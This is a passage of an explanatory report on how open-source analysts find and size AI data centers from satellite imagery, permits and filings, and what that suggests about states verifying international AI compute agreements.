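# Open-source tracking of AI data centers and chip flows as a test of what states could detect

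## What open-source trackers do and why it matters for AI agreements

Open-source analysts work outside government and use only material that the public can get or buy. Some search for AI data centers using commercial satellite images, building permits, power filings and company statements. They publish or sell estimates of where the sites are, how much electricity each can use and how many chips each holds. Others trace chips smuggled past export controls. No agreement among states to limit or report their largest AI computing clusters is in force, so nobody knows from experience whether one state could find a cluster that another had hidden. What these analysts find and miss is indirect evidence of what a state could detect.

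States monitoring an AI agreement would need to find undeclared clusters, which are groups of AI chips that the agreement requires a state to report but that the state has not reported. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls for warning that is reliable and comes before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. How much time that leaves depends on how fast data centers are built. For the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power capacity ranges from 1 to 3.6 years, and the low figure is a company's own projection.

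### National technical means

*National technical means* are the methods a state uses to check another state's compliance with an agreement from outside that state's territory and without its help. The physicists Garwin and Sagdeev trace the precedent to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), the ABM Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union openly accepted such monitoring and banned interference with it. On the same day, 26 May 1972, the two states signed a companion agreement that froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. Its text, reproduced in Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), repeats the rule almost word for word. Each party undertook to use the national technical means at its disposal, not to interfere with the other's, and not to impede them through deliberate concealment. Neither text lists the means, but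 the usual example is satellite reconnaissance, as in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's summary of the ABM Treaty (2017). The United States had been doing this since the Corona program of 1960 (Göttsche and Glaser, *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*, 2021).

The concealment rule did not require either state to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports that builders in China often put a rectangular building over the electrical substation that an analyst would like to see. If negotiators copied the exemption into an AI agreement, builders could keep doing this without violating it.

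The negotiators of 1972 also chose to count things that a satellite could see. They froze the number of fixed land-based launchers and agreed that the dimensions of a missile silo could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent, which an analyst can check from a photograph. The agreement did not cover mobile missiles, although the United States had wanted them banned because they would be hard to verify. A large data center is like a silo in that it stays in place and takes a year or more to build. A single AI chip is more like a mobile missile, but it is much smaller and has a civilian market.

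Proposals for AI agreements rely on remote detection to very different degrees. Wasil and colleagues rely on it most. They put remote sensing first among five methods that a state could use without the other's consent, and expect satellites to pick out specialized cooling units and infrared sensors to reveal the heat of concealed sites. (They also count whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence as "national technical means"; the narrower sense above excludes informants inside the other state.) *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also says that a verifier must rule out hidden data centers and large scattered collections of chips. But of its six main layers of verification, the one closest to remote detection is the work of intelligence agencies, and it lists satellite images and open-source information among the "less robust" supplements.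 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret buildings, because covert data centers may be difficult to detect and advances in distributed training will let many smaller sites act as one.

Much of this is an empirical disagreement about how well outside observation works. The disagreement remains even if states choose to track chips, because once some chips escape tracking, someone has to find out where they went.

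### What an AI data center consists of

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat. The AI work runs on chips called accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascend chips. A server combines several accelerators with ordinary processors, memory and networking, and operators stack servers in cabinets called racks. One standard Nvidia rack, the GB200 NVL72, holds 72 accelerators. It is a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a rack in a data center that does no AI work, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

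At that density, blowing air over the chips is no longer enough to cool them. Instead, a liquid runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes its heat to water, which carries it out of the computer rooms. Operators then commonly use one of two kinds of chiller, which are in effect very large refrigerators. A water-cooled chiller moves the heat into a second loop of water that runs outdoors to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates. An air-cooled chiller uses rows of fans to draw outside air across its coils. Both designs put bulky equipment in the open, beside the building or on its roof. Amazon's standard buildings are an exception, with no obvious fans outside, though one of them can still house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

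Electricity usually arrives through a substation, where transformers lower the grid's voltage. Some sites also burn natural gas in their own turbines, at least until the grid connection is ready. Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand in rows along the buildings and take over when the main supply fails. The plans for one of the data centers Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic include 238 backup generators.

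Analysts using satellite imagery estimate how many chips a data center holds from its cooling equipment, substation and generators, because the chips themselves aren't visible. Every such estimate requires several conversions, and the errors in each one carry through to the chip count.

### Megawatts and H100-equivalents

Trackers measure a data center's size in megawatts (MW) of either IT power or facility power. IT power is the maximum electrical power available to the servers, network and storage. Facility power also includes cooling, conversion losses, lighting and other overhead, which typically add 20 to 50%. The ratio of facility power to IT power is the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE). Across the 96 sites that Epoch AI covers, IT power totals 15.1 gigawatts and facility power 19.6, a ratio of 1.3. A company that announces "one gigawatt" may mean either figure. Both figures are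 capacities, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity.

Power alone doesn't tell how much computing a site can do, since newer accelerators do more per watt. For that, trackers use H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance on 8-bit numbers, a format common in AI training. An H100 peaks at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second, so:

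H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Take a made-up cluster of 100,000 accelerators, each drawing 1 kilowatt and peaking at 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Epoch AI derives overhead factors for Nvidia's GB200 systems of 1.53 from chips to whole servers and 1.14 from servers to all IT equipment, and it uses a peak PUE of 1.4 from there to the facility. Then:

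- the accelerators alone draw 100,000 × 1 kW = 100 MW
- IT power is 100 × 1.53 × 1.14 ≈ 174 MW
- facility power is 174 × 1.4 ≈ 244 MW
- computing capacity is 100,000 × 5 ÷ 1.979 ≈ 253,000 H100e

An analyst who measured 244 MW at the substation and forgot to account for the overheads would estimate almost two and a half times as many accelerators as the site has.

The number of H100e per megawatt also varies from site to site. By Epoch's estimates, the Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power of any known AI data center, 1,037 MW, and 818,000 H100e. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has less power, 946 MW, but more computing capacity, 1,112,000 H100e. New Carlisle therefore has about 790 H100e per megawatt and Colossus 2 about 1,175, because Amazon installs its own Trainium chips while SpaceXAI mostly buys from Nvidia. Negotiators would have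 to decide whether to limit power or computing capacity. Power is easier to estimate from outside. Computing capacity is closer to what they would care about, but verifying it requires knowing what kind of chip is in the racks.

### Who the trackers are

Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes the most detailed public tracking. Its Frontier Data Centers Hub opened in November 2025 with 13 large sites in the United States and has since grown to 96, including some abroad. For each site, the hub lists power, computing capacity, capital cost and a construction timeline, often with annotated satellite images. Anyone may reuse the data with credit. Epoch also publishes its formulas and some of its mistakes, which is unusual and is the most valuable part for judging what states could detect.

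SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, tracks far more facilities and sells its data. Its *Datacenter Industry Model* covers more than 5,000 facilities, using property records, permits, power data, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images analyzed with the help of computer vision. Subscribers get a spreadsheet with quarterly updates and forecasts to 2032. The firm markets it to cloud companies, chip and equipment vendors, and investors. Outsiders can't see the estimates or check how often they are right, which makes the coverage claim hard to evaluate.

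Other companies sell narrower products. SynMax, a satellite analytics firm, offers a subscription called Vulcan. SynMax's *UK data center delays are coming* describes it as combining "satellite-verified construction data and timeline modeling across thousands of projects". Using the firm's data, the *Financial Times* reported on 16 April 2026 that almost 40% of US data center projects were at risk of falling behind schedule, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. Companies denied the delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*.

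The British company SatVu takes thermal images from satellites. It tells investors in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that warm chillers and substations prove a site has begun to run, often days or weeks before the owner announces it. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported that the company's HotSat-2 satellite began commercial service on 29 June 2026, with defense and intelligence customers among the buyers. These are a vendor's claims about its own product. The demonstration image that SatVu (2025) released, at a resolution of 3.5 meters, shows a bitcoin miner's data center in Rockdale, Texas. Bitcoin machines turn electricity into heat just as accelerators do, so a thermal image of a busy site doesn't show whether it is mining bitcoin or running AI.

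The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization that has long analyzed satellite images of nuclear sites, took up data centers in 2026. Its free guide, *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, explains which features an analyst can recognize at what resolution and includes one case from the United Arab Emirates and one from Memphis. The guide recommends satellite imagery as one element of verification for future international agreements. In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz had argued that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to extract from images. (Heim also coauthored the six-layer scheme in which satellite images are only a supplement.) The Federation concedes that the images do not show the chips but defends them as a check on construction and a basis for broad estimates of capacity. The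 guide's author had worked on Epoch's annotations, so agreement between the guide and Epoch about a site is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate teams would be.

Investigative reporters also have sources for information that satellite companies don't sell. Epoch, for example, first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*.

### A usable test, with a large gap in it

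Open-source tracking is a better test of state detection than a thought experiment or a tabletop exercise because the sites are real, the estimates are dated, and permits or company disclosures eventually show that some of the estimates are wrong. Epoch once put a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. Government analysts looking at the same roof could make the same mistake, which under an agreement might lead to a false accusation.

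Finding these sites is a limited test of detection because most of them are not hidden. Owners announce them, apply for permits and bring in thousands of construction workers. In a typical case, Epoch's analysts read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, searched that county on Google Earth, found freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Without the tip, they would have had to search the whole country. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite imagery poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, even very large ones, because the buildings can look too generic.

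States would have a harder task than the trackers, because they would be looking for sites whose owners want them hidden. But they would also have better satellites, intercepted communications and informants, which they already use to search for undeclared nuclear sites. There is no public measurement of which difference is larger. Epoch estimates that its hub covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%), but the hub concentrates on the biggest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Much of the remainder may therefore be sites that Epoch has not tried to find, so the trackers' misses should not be read as successful concealment.

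Some of the work depends much less on the owner's openness than finding the site does. With the right coordinates, an analyst can count the fans on an outdoor chiller even if the company never issued a press release. Some places are also closer to the hard case than Texas or Mississippi. Outside the United States, permits are often not public, and the Federation names China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as low-transparency countries where imagery would be particularly useful.

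## Finding a site and recognizing it as an AI data center

Most searches for an AI data center start with text that names a company and a place. Epoch AI gets its leads from company announcements, news reports, other organizations' databases, social media posts, and its own earlier list of large computing clusters, which already included OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Utilities can be just as helpful. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Memphis utility marked the locations of substations for Elon Musk's Colossus data center on a Google Earth image in July 2024.

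### From a text lead to a high-resolution image

Many leads give only a city or a county. Epoch's analysts then look through published satellite images of the area. If that fails, they use AI tools to search for documents with a more exact address. Permit applications are especially useful because they can include the address, the owner and even blueprints. Data centers in the United States normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and local governments typically post permit documents online.

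Without a permit to work from, an analyst has to look for the site by eye, starting with free satellite images. The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the same places often, but each pixel covers a square 10 meters on a side. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how small a cluster each detection method could find, estimates that a 10-megawatt data center has a floor area of about 2,000 square meters, or 20 pixels. At this resolution, an analyst can see forest turn into bare soil and later a roof appear, but can't tell what stands on the roof, since even the 5.5-meter fans on Google's cooling towers in Omaha are smaller than one pixel.

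Google Earth is sharper and also free, but users are limited to the dates it offers. Analysts have to pay for anything better. Epoch buys mostly through a reseller, SkyWatch, which sells existing images and can also direct a satellite to take new ones. According to the Federation, an analyst needs a resolution of 50 centimeters or better to identify the main equipment. Counting the small fans on a chiller requires a resolution of about 30 centimeters.

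The Federation gives image prices from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At $15, imaging a county of 2,000 square kilometers once would cost $30,000, and imaging a country of 500,000 square kilometers once would cost $7.5 million. Analysts on a research budget therefore use the free images to decide which areas to buy images of.

### Madison County and New Albany

Epoch began its search for Amazon's data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, with a lead from the *New York Times*, located cleared land on Google Earth, and then identified the site by matching a sharper image to Amazon's Indiana site. The match was particularly useful because Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* still lists the type of cooling there as unknown, although its timeline mentions chillers being installed. Matching only works when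 a builder repeats a design, so analysts could not use it to identify a secret government cluster in a one-off building or a copy of an ordinary warehouse.

The cleared land was also easy to notice because some of it stayed bare for so long. Clearing began in October 2023, and in June 2026 the last three of the twelve planned buildings were still only faint outlines, so some part of the site looked like a construction site for more than two and a half years.

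Amazon made little effort to hide these sites. The commercial directory Baxtel describes a $10 billion project, the largest capital investment in Mississippi's history, and names both properties, the county's "Mega Site" outside Canton and a site in Ridgeland. Epoch AI's *Amazon Ridgeland* estimates 228 MW of IT power at the Ridgeland site. Epoch's sources for the Canton site also include a SemiAnalysis article with an image of the site labeled as an Amazon and Anthropic project.

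Epoch's analysts found some other sites by accident. While searching a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for part of Meta's Prometheus data center, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about. Epoch mentions no article or permit that had pointed there first, so this is the closest its account comes to discovery from imagery. But the analysts were already looking at a business park where they expected a data center, so they were much more likely to find others there than in a randomly chosen town. Prometheus itself would have been hard to match with a known design because it combines weatherproof tents, rented space and Meta's usual buildings, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

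Epoch doesn't publish a count of sites by how it found them. None of the cases it describes was found from imagery alone, without some text first pointing to the area. This doesn't prove that such a search would fail, because Epoch had so many announcements to follow up that it had little reason to search whole countries by eye. It says it is expanding its use of satellite images to find obscure sites.

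*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) also started with text and then turned to images. It took addresses from commercial records, matched them to building outlines on OpenStreetMap, a free public map, and then inspected images of each building. The images were useful for confirming a site, because large operators reuse designs and group their buildings on campuses. The paper also notes that a listed address may be old or belong to another building on the campus, and that the image may be older than the data center. An analyst who sees no data center at a reported address therefore can't rule one out.

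### Telling a data center from a warehouse

From above, a data center is a large, pale, flat-roofed box, and so are most warehouses and many factories. Epoch's analysts separate them by three kinds of equipment, which they look for in combination:

- **External cooling.** Analysts look for rectangular units with fans on top, which in some images look like dark holes.
- **Backup generators.** These are smaller rectangular units in a regular row along the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks. They have no fans on top, which is how the Federation tells them from chillers.
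- **A substation.** In the United States it is usually an open gray slab with boxes, thin steel frames and cables. Besides the enclosed ones in China, where the cables still show, the Federation reports indoor substations in the United Arab Emirates, where the climate is a reason to put them under a roof.

Warehouses are easier to rule out because they have trucks and loading bays around their edges and little else. Other buildings share some of a data center's equipment, and for these the useful clue is how much cooling a building has for its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government survey in which 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A cooling tower on a huge building is therefore weak evidence of a data center, but a whole array of them beside a 2,000-square-meter building is very unusual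 and worth a closer look.

A substation next to a data center can also be misleading, because it may supply something else, and the image won't show whether it does.

Cryptocurrency mines are harder to rule out, because they too draw a large, steady load and need heavy cooling. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of them in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW and individual sites of up to 500 MW. Backup generators may help distinguish the two, since a miner can stop when the power fails and so has less reason to pay for backup, but nobody seems to have published a test of how reliable that clue is. Thermal images don't distinguish them, even when taken over a whole day. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay at a steady temperature, but a mine's chips also run constantly.

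Ordinary cloud data centers, which store files and run websites, can have all three kinds of equipment too. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish them from AI data centers. Unusually heavy cooling for the floor area suggests AI work, because AI racks draw much more power, but there is no clear threshold, and Amazon's AI buildings would not stand out this way. Trackers often settle the question with written sources that show who owns the building, which chips the owner has been buying, and what the company has said about the site. A state looking for a cluster that another state has concealed may have no such sources, and could be left with a list of data centers and no way to tell from images which ones an agreement covers.

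### The Federation's imagery study

The Federation's study examined what an analyst can and can't learn from ordinary daylight satellite images. The author, a trained imagery analyst, applied the same methods to two sites whose locations were already known.

The first was a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, which the developer Khazna had announced as a 100 MW facility with 20 data halls. The author compared a sequence of free images from May 2024 to November 2025 with the company's statements. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows a new perimeter and disturbed soil. On 21 April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was not close to complete until around August. The author allows that Khazna may have meant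 something else by "steel structures".

The earliest image, taken in May 2024 before the announcement, matters most for discovery. It shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units, with a housing development to the east. Nothing in it would have suggested a data center to someone who didn't know one was planned. Builders install the equipment that identifies a data center near the end of construction, after the roof. An analyst can therefore notice new construction early, but needs another source to identify it as a data center at that stage.

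The second site was Colossus in Memphis, where the author practiced identifying equipment. The images showed three substations, two types of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a group of gas turbines. The turbines had already caused a local dispute. Permits were available to the company for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs taken from a chartered airplane in spring 2025 showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. In a satellite image from October 2025, the author counted 12, within the 15 allowed by then. This is a small example of outsiders checking a declared limit by counting objects in an image, although the excess was found in photographs taken from an airplane, which a foreign state could refuse to let in.

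The author could not determine the number or type of chips, what cooling equipment was inside a building, or how fast the fans outside were turning. Images of a finished site show little about whether it is operating, because the main visible change is the number of parked cars. The author thinks images taken during construction might show where the racks will go, and therefore how many there will be, but did not test this. Neither case tested finding an unknown site. The study describes automated detection of data centers as "primarily conceptual at present", because it would need a large number of training images and a model that could distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings.

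### Searching wide areas by machine

Joshua Clymer published a data center classifier in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW and included a small university cluster.

The score above 10 MW is less impressive than it sounds because Koopmanschap and Barten's summary doesn't give the number of sites behind it. If the classifier had been right on 12 out of 12 sites, for example, its true miss rate could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. The summary also omits how many ordinary buildings the classifier wrongly flagged, which matters at least as much when searching a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10 MW figure depends on this single analysis.

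Work on other targets suggests how well a program trained to find AI data centers might perform. Faunalytics' *Using Satellite Imagery To Spot Industrial Animal Farms* describes a model that found 89% of the industrial farms in the countries it was trained on, and 91% of the buildings it flagged were farms. But long barns and manure lagoons are more distinctive than a plain white building with chillers. The researchers also focused their search of new countries on regions with high ammonia pollution, a common sign of intensive farming, and AI data centers emit nothing that would narrow a search as easily.

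A general-purpose detector, which looks for whatever object the user types in, works much worse than one trained for the task. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested several on aerial images of everyday objects. Those that flagged few objects found under 4% of what was there. The one that flagged objects most readily found more, but produced 2.2 false alarms for every correct detection. Newer models may well do better.

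False alarms are a problem even for a very good program, because almost every building it examines is something else. Take an invented country with 10 million buildings, 50 of which contain undeclared AI clusters. An invented program catches 90% of the clusters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other buildings. The share of flagged buildings that are real clusters is then:

(0.9 × 50) ÷ (0.9 × 50 + 0.001 × 9,999,950) ≈ 45 ÷ 10,045 ≈ 0.45%

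Finding each cluster would require checking more than 220 buildings. For half the flagged buildings to actually contain clusters, the program could wrongly flag only about one building in 220,000. To show that it met this error rate, its developers would have to run it on roughly 670,000 ordinary buildings without a false alarm.

Published test scores can hide this. If the makers tested the same program on equal numbers of clusters and ordinary buildings, 99.9% of its flags would be correct. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) describes a real case of the underlying mistake, in a service that looks for underwater ocean waves in radar images. Its developers trained the model on equal numbers of images with and without waves, before they knew how rare the waves were in practice, and continued to do so for several later versions. They now put avoiding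 false alarms first and accept missing up to a fifth of the waves, partly because each new version searches the whole archive again and may find what the last one missed. A state could also repeat its search, since a data center stays where it is, but finding a cluster two years late could defeat the purpose of the agreement.

Ten thousand false leads are still manageable for a government. At $500 per high-resolution image, checking them all would cost $5 million. Suppose analysts looking at those images correctly keep 90% of the real clusters and wrongly keep 1% of the rest:

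| Invented example | Undeclared clusters left | Other buildings left |
|---|---|---|
| All buildings | 50 | 9,999,950 |
| After the automated search | 45 | about 10,000 |
| After analysts check the images | about 40 | about 100 |

The state now has a list of about 140 buildings, most of them innocent, and buying more images would not improve it much. The 1% figure is probably optimistic, because the buildings that fool the program would tend to be cryptocurrency mines and ordinary cloud data centers, which would also fool a person. To narrow the list further, the state would need other sources, such as power records, an informant or an inspection, and asking to inspect an innocent building strains diplomatic relations.

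The number of false leads falls in proportion to the number of buildings searched. A program can compare free Sentinel-2 images taken a year apart and pick out new construction. If that cut the 10 million buildings to 100,000, the same 0.1% error rate would produce about 100 false leads before anyone had bought an image. But the search would then skip every building that was already standing, and the Federation notes that smaller data centers can go into existing commercial and industrial buildings.

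## How soon after construction began each large site was noticed

*Detection lag* is the time from the first visible ground work at a site to its first public identification as an AI data center. What a party to an agreement needs is *warning time*, which is whatever remains before the site can run:

warning time = build time − detection lag

Build time runs from the first ground work until the site reaches the capacity that the agreement restricts. During the warning time, a state has to confirm its finding, raise it with the other state, perhaps ask for an inspection, and decide what to do if the other state refuses.

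Whether a state has time to act depends on how long a site takes to build as well as how soon analysts notice it. If they take six months to notice, a state has more than three years left at a site that takes 3.6 years to build, but only six months at one that takes a year. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that xAI (now SpaceXAI) built its first Colossus data center in Memphis in 122 days. With a six-month lag, a state would have noticed it about two months after xAI finished. Ontiveros and colleagues add that chips start running some time after a building is ready, and that training a model takes longer still, so the real deadline is slightly later than the end of construction.

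### Build times and the gaps between images

Epoch AI's range of 1 to 3.6 years to reach one gigawatt covers the large American sites it tracked first. Epoch measures from when satellite images or local permits show land clearing to when documents, company statements or images first show facility power of at least a gigawatt. Because this evidence arrives at irregular intervals, a site may already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW when Epoch first records it above one, which overstates the build time. Epoch can also understate the build time by noticing the start of construction late.

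GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gave roughly the same range for the time from construction to operation, but sites begin operating well before they reach a gigawatt. The first cluster at Colossus 2 came online less than eight months after crews started clearing land. When Epoch has no better evidence of when a site began operating, it assumes 150 days after the roof was finished, to allow for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. It assumes longer if the cooling or power equipment is still missing.

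Low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, weather permitting. A site that takes a year to build would appear in about 120 of them, or 40 if clouds spoiled two thirds, which is enough to notice cleared land within weeks. The high-resolution images that show equipment are much rarer. Epoch shows five for the 16 months from the first land clearing at Colossus 2 to June 2026, or about one every three months. For Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, it shows seven over 34 months, or about one every five months. A state with its own satellites could look more often, but for an analyst relying on images like these, much of a fast build could happen between one image and the next.

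### Dates for six large sites

Dashes in the table mark unconfirmed dates.

| Site | First ground work | First public identification | Earliest clue | First capacity estimate | First operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | — | By July 2024 | Utility's map of planned substations | — | 122 days after the start |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 28 Feb 2025 | By May 2025 | Statement from the local chamber of commerce | 16 Sep 2025, from chillers | About 19 Oct 2025 |
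| Stargate, Abilene | — | — | — | — | About 15 months after the start |
| Anthropic–Amazon, New Carlisle | — | — | — | — | By May 2026 |
| Huawei Horinger | 8 Oct 2023 | — | Official ceremony | — | 11 June 2025 |
| Envision Galaxy, Ulanqab | Probably second half of 2025 | Form dated Dec 2025, or earlier | Registration with local officials, 26 Jan 2025 | Form dated Dec 2025, from the developer | 6 Aug 2026, according to the developer |

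The 15 months for Abilene come from Ontiveros and colleagues, who write that xAI did in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15. They don't name the site, but those three companies are behind Abilene. The New Carlisle entry comes from the website Tech Jacks Solutions, which reported that Epoch's May 2026 data put the site's current capacity at 1.1 GW. Only the other three sites have ground work dated well enough to discuss the lag before they were noticed.

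Land clearing at Colossus 2 began on 28 February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a week before the site purchase that Ontiveros and colleagues treat as the start of the project. By May, the Greater Memphis Chamber was publicly discussing where the project's gas turbines would go. The project was therefore noticed at most about three months after clearing began, and at least four and a half months before its first cluster came online.

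Publishing the site's capacity took longer. Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 air-cooled chillers on the site by 22 August and published the count in an article on 16 September, 200 days after the land clearing and 33 days before the first cluster came online. SemiAnalysis's paying clients may have known sooner, because the article drew on data the firm was already selling. Epoch counted 121 chillers on 8 September, so the two teams' counts nearly matched.

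Huawei held an official ceremony before clearing the land at Horinger, so anyone following the local news could have known about the project from the first day. Identifying which parts were for AI took longer. Crews cleared three zones at once, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* attributes AI work only to the two that later received enough cooling for it. The first AI building was structurally complete by 24 February 2025, more than 16 months after the ground work began. Epoch dates its first operation to 11 June, partly because colored fringes around the cooling fans in an image show that the blades were turning. An analyst relying on images alone might have noticed the campus as soon as construction began but taken well over a year to identify its purpose.

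### The Galaxy Campus

Envision, a Chinese wind turbine maker, announced on 6 August 2026 that it had commissioned an AI data center in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Envision (2026) called the site the Galaxy Campus and said its 120,000-square-meter building was the largest single AI data center building in the world. SemiAnalysis visited in September and published its account, "We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia", on 7 November.

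Al Jazeera's open-source unit examined satellite images of the site. According to Lebanon24's summary of the investigation, the site was farmland and a small village in July 2025. About 15 months later, it had huge buildings, the first phase was in service, and work continued on the rest.

Someone reading Chinese local government websites could have found the campus much earlier. Envision's Ulanqab subsidiary had to submit an environmental form for the campus's substation, 远景（乌兰察布）科技开发有限公司's *建设项目环境影响报告表* (2025), which the Inner Mongolian environment department put online. The form, dated December 2025, uses a project name that translates as "zero-carbon AI computing industrial park", so an analyst wouldn't have had to infer the purpose from the cooling. It gives the center of the substation to a thousandth of an arcsecond (about three centimeters on the ground), the electrical load of each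 phase, and the year each phase would open. The earliest event in its project history is a registration with the local investment office on 26 January 2025, about half a year before Al Jazeera's images of farmland. It isn't clear whether outsiders could look up the registration at the time.

The subsidiary also stated in the form that construction of the first phase had not begun. It can't have written this before 25 December, because the form includes noise measurements from that day. The statement is puzzling because, taken literally, it leaves 224 days, including an Inner Mongolian winter, to build and equip an enormous building. xAI took about as long to get its first cluster running at Colossus 2, but it started with an existing warehouse.

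The statement is probably wrong, or true only in some formal sense. Regulators had reviewed the environmental report for the first phase but had not yet approved it, and the form barred work on the substation until they did, so a company that had started early would have had good reason not to mention it. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* reports from SemiAnalysis's visit that Envision built the first phase in less than a year. Since the site was still farmland in July 2025, this suggests that construction started in the late summer or autumn of that year. Data Center Map's *Envision Galaxy Campus*, a trade directory entry, lists construction as scheduled from April 2025, but Al Jazeera's images seem to rule that out. Free satellite images of the published coordinates should date the start to within a few weeks.

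The warning time depends almost entirely on which clue a state acted on. The January registration would have given it 557 days before Envision commissioned the first phase, the substation form at most 224 days, and the press release none. A state that learned of the campus from SemiAnalysis's article would have found out 93 days after the commissioning.

It may also have been premature to call the campus "commissioned" in August. Lebanon24 dates its handover to customers to late October, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists it as newly operational on 1 November. Measuring to the late October date adds about 12 weeks to each of those warning times, though the SemiAnalysis article would still have appeared slightly after the handover.

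In July 2026 a data center company near Datong, in Shanxi province, prepared the same kind of form for a substation, but the public version leaves the coordinates blank (山西中云智谷数据科技有限责任公司, *建设项目环境影响报告表*, 2026). The form still names the town and the industrial base, so an analyst could probably find the site. But the project's name mentions only "green big data", so it is unclear from the name whether the project has anything to do with AI.

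### Reconciling the capacity figures

Published figures for the Galaxy Campus run from 118 MW to 3 GW. Most of them are compatible, because they describe different things:

| Figure | Who gives it | What it probably measures |
|---|---|---|
| 118 MW | Epoch AI | IT power of the first phase |
| 120 MW | Tom's Hardware, from SemiAnalysis | IT power of the first phase |
| 160 MW | Envision's subsidiary | Total electrical load of the first phase |
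| Nearly 200 MW | Lebanon24, from Al Jazeera | First phase, basis unclear |
| 480 MW | Envision's subsidiary | Total load of the two phases planned in 2025 |
| 800 MW | Tom's Hardware, from SemiAnalysis | IT power of four phases, planned for the end of 2027 |
| Over 2 GW | Envision | Planned capacity of the whole campus |
| 3 GW | Tom's Hardware, from SemiAnalysis | Envision's plans across Inner Mongolia |

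The 120 and 160 MW figures are consistent if the first is IT power and the second is facility power, since their ratio of 1.33 is close to the average of 1.3 across Epoch's sites. The 480 MW would then correspond to about 360 MW of IT power, or three blocks the size of the first phase. Envision seems to have changed its phases since then, as SemiAnalysis counts four. At the same ratio, 800 MW of IT power would need about 1,070 MW in total, so reaching 2 GW would require expansion beyond those four phases.

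The figure of nearly 200 MW is harder to explain. It would imply about 65% overhead on top of 120 MW, which is above the usual range and odd for a campus that SemiAnalysis says has no central chillers. Lebanon24 is also a second-hand source. The best estimate for the first phase is therefore about 120 MW of IT power.

The 2 GW figure has caused the most confusion. Enerdata's headline, *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)*, suggests that the full capacity had opened, but the article gives 120 MW for the first phase. Chinese coverage was clearer. The *Inner Mongolia Daily* described 2 GW as the park's total planned capacity in *超级算力枢纽“远景乌兰察布星河基地”投产* (海军 and 张, 2026), as did the business news outlet Yicai in *远景科技乌兰察布超级算力枢纽投产，总规划电力容量2GW* (陆, 2026).

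Envision's claim that the building can support a million accelerators must also refer to the distant future. Dividing 120 MW among a million chips would give each one 120 watts, but a standard 72-chip Nvidia rack draws more than 1,300 watts per chip. At 2 GW, each chip would have 2,000 watts, which is plausible.

### Announced sites and sites that analysts found first

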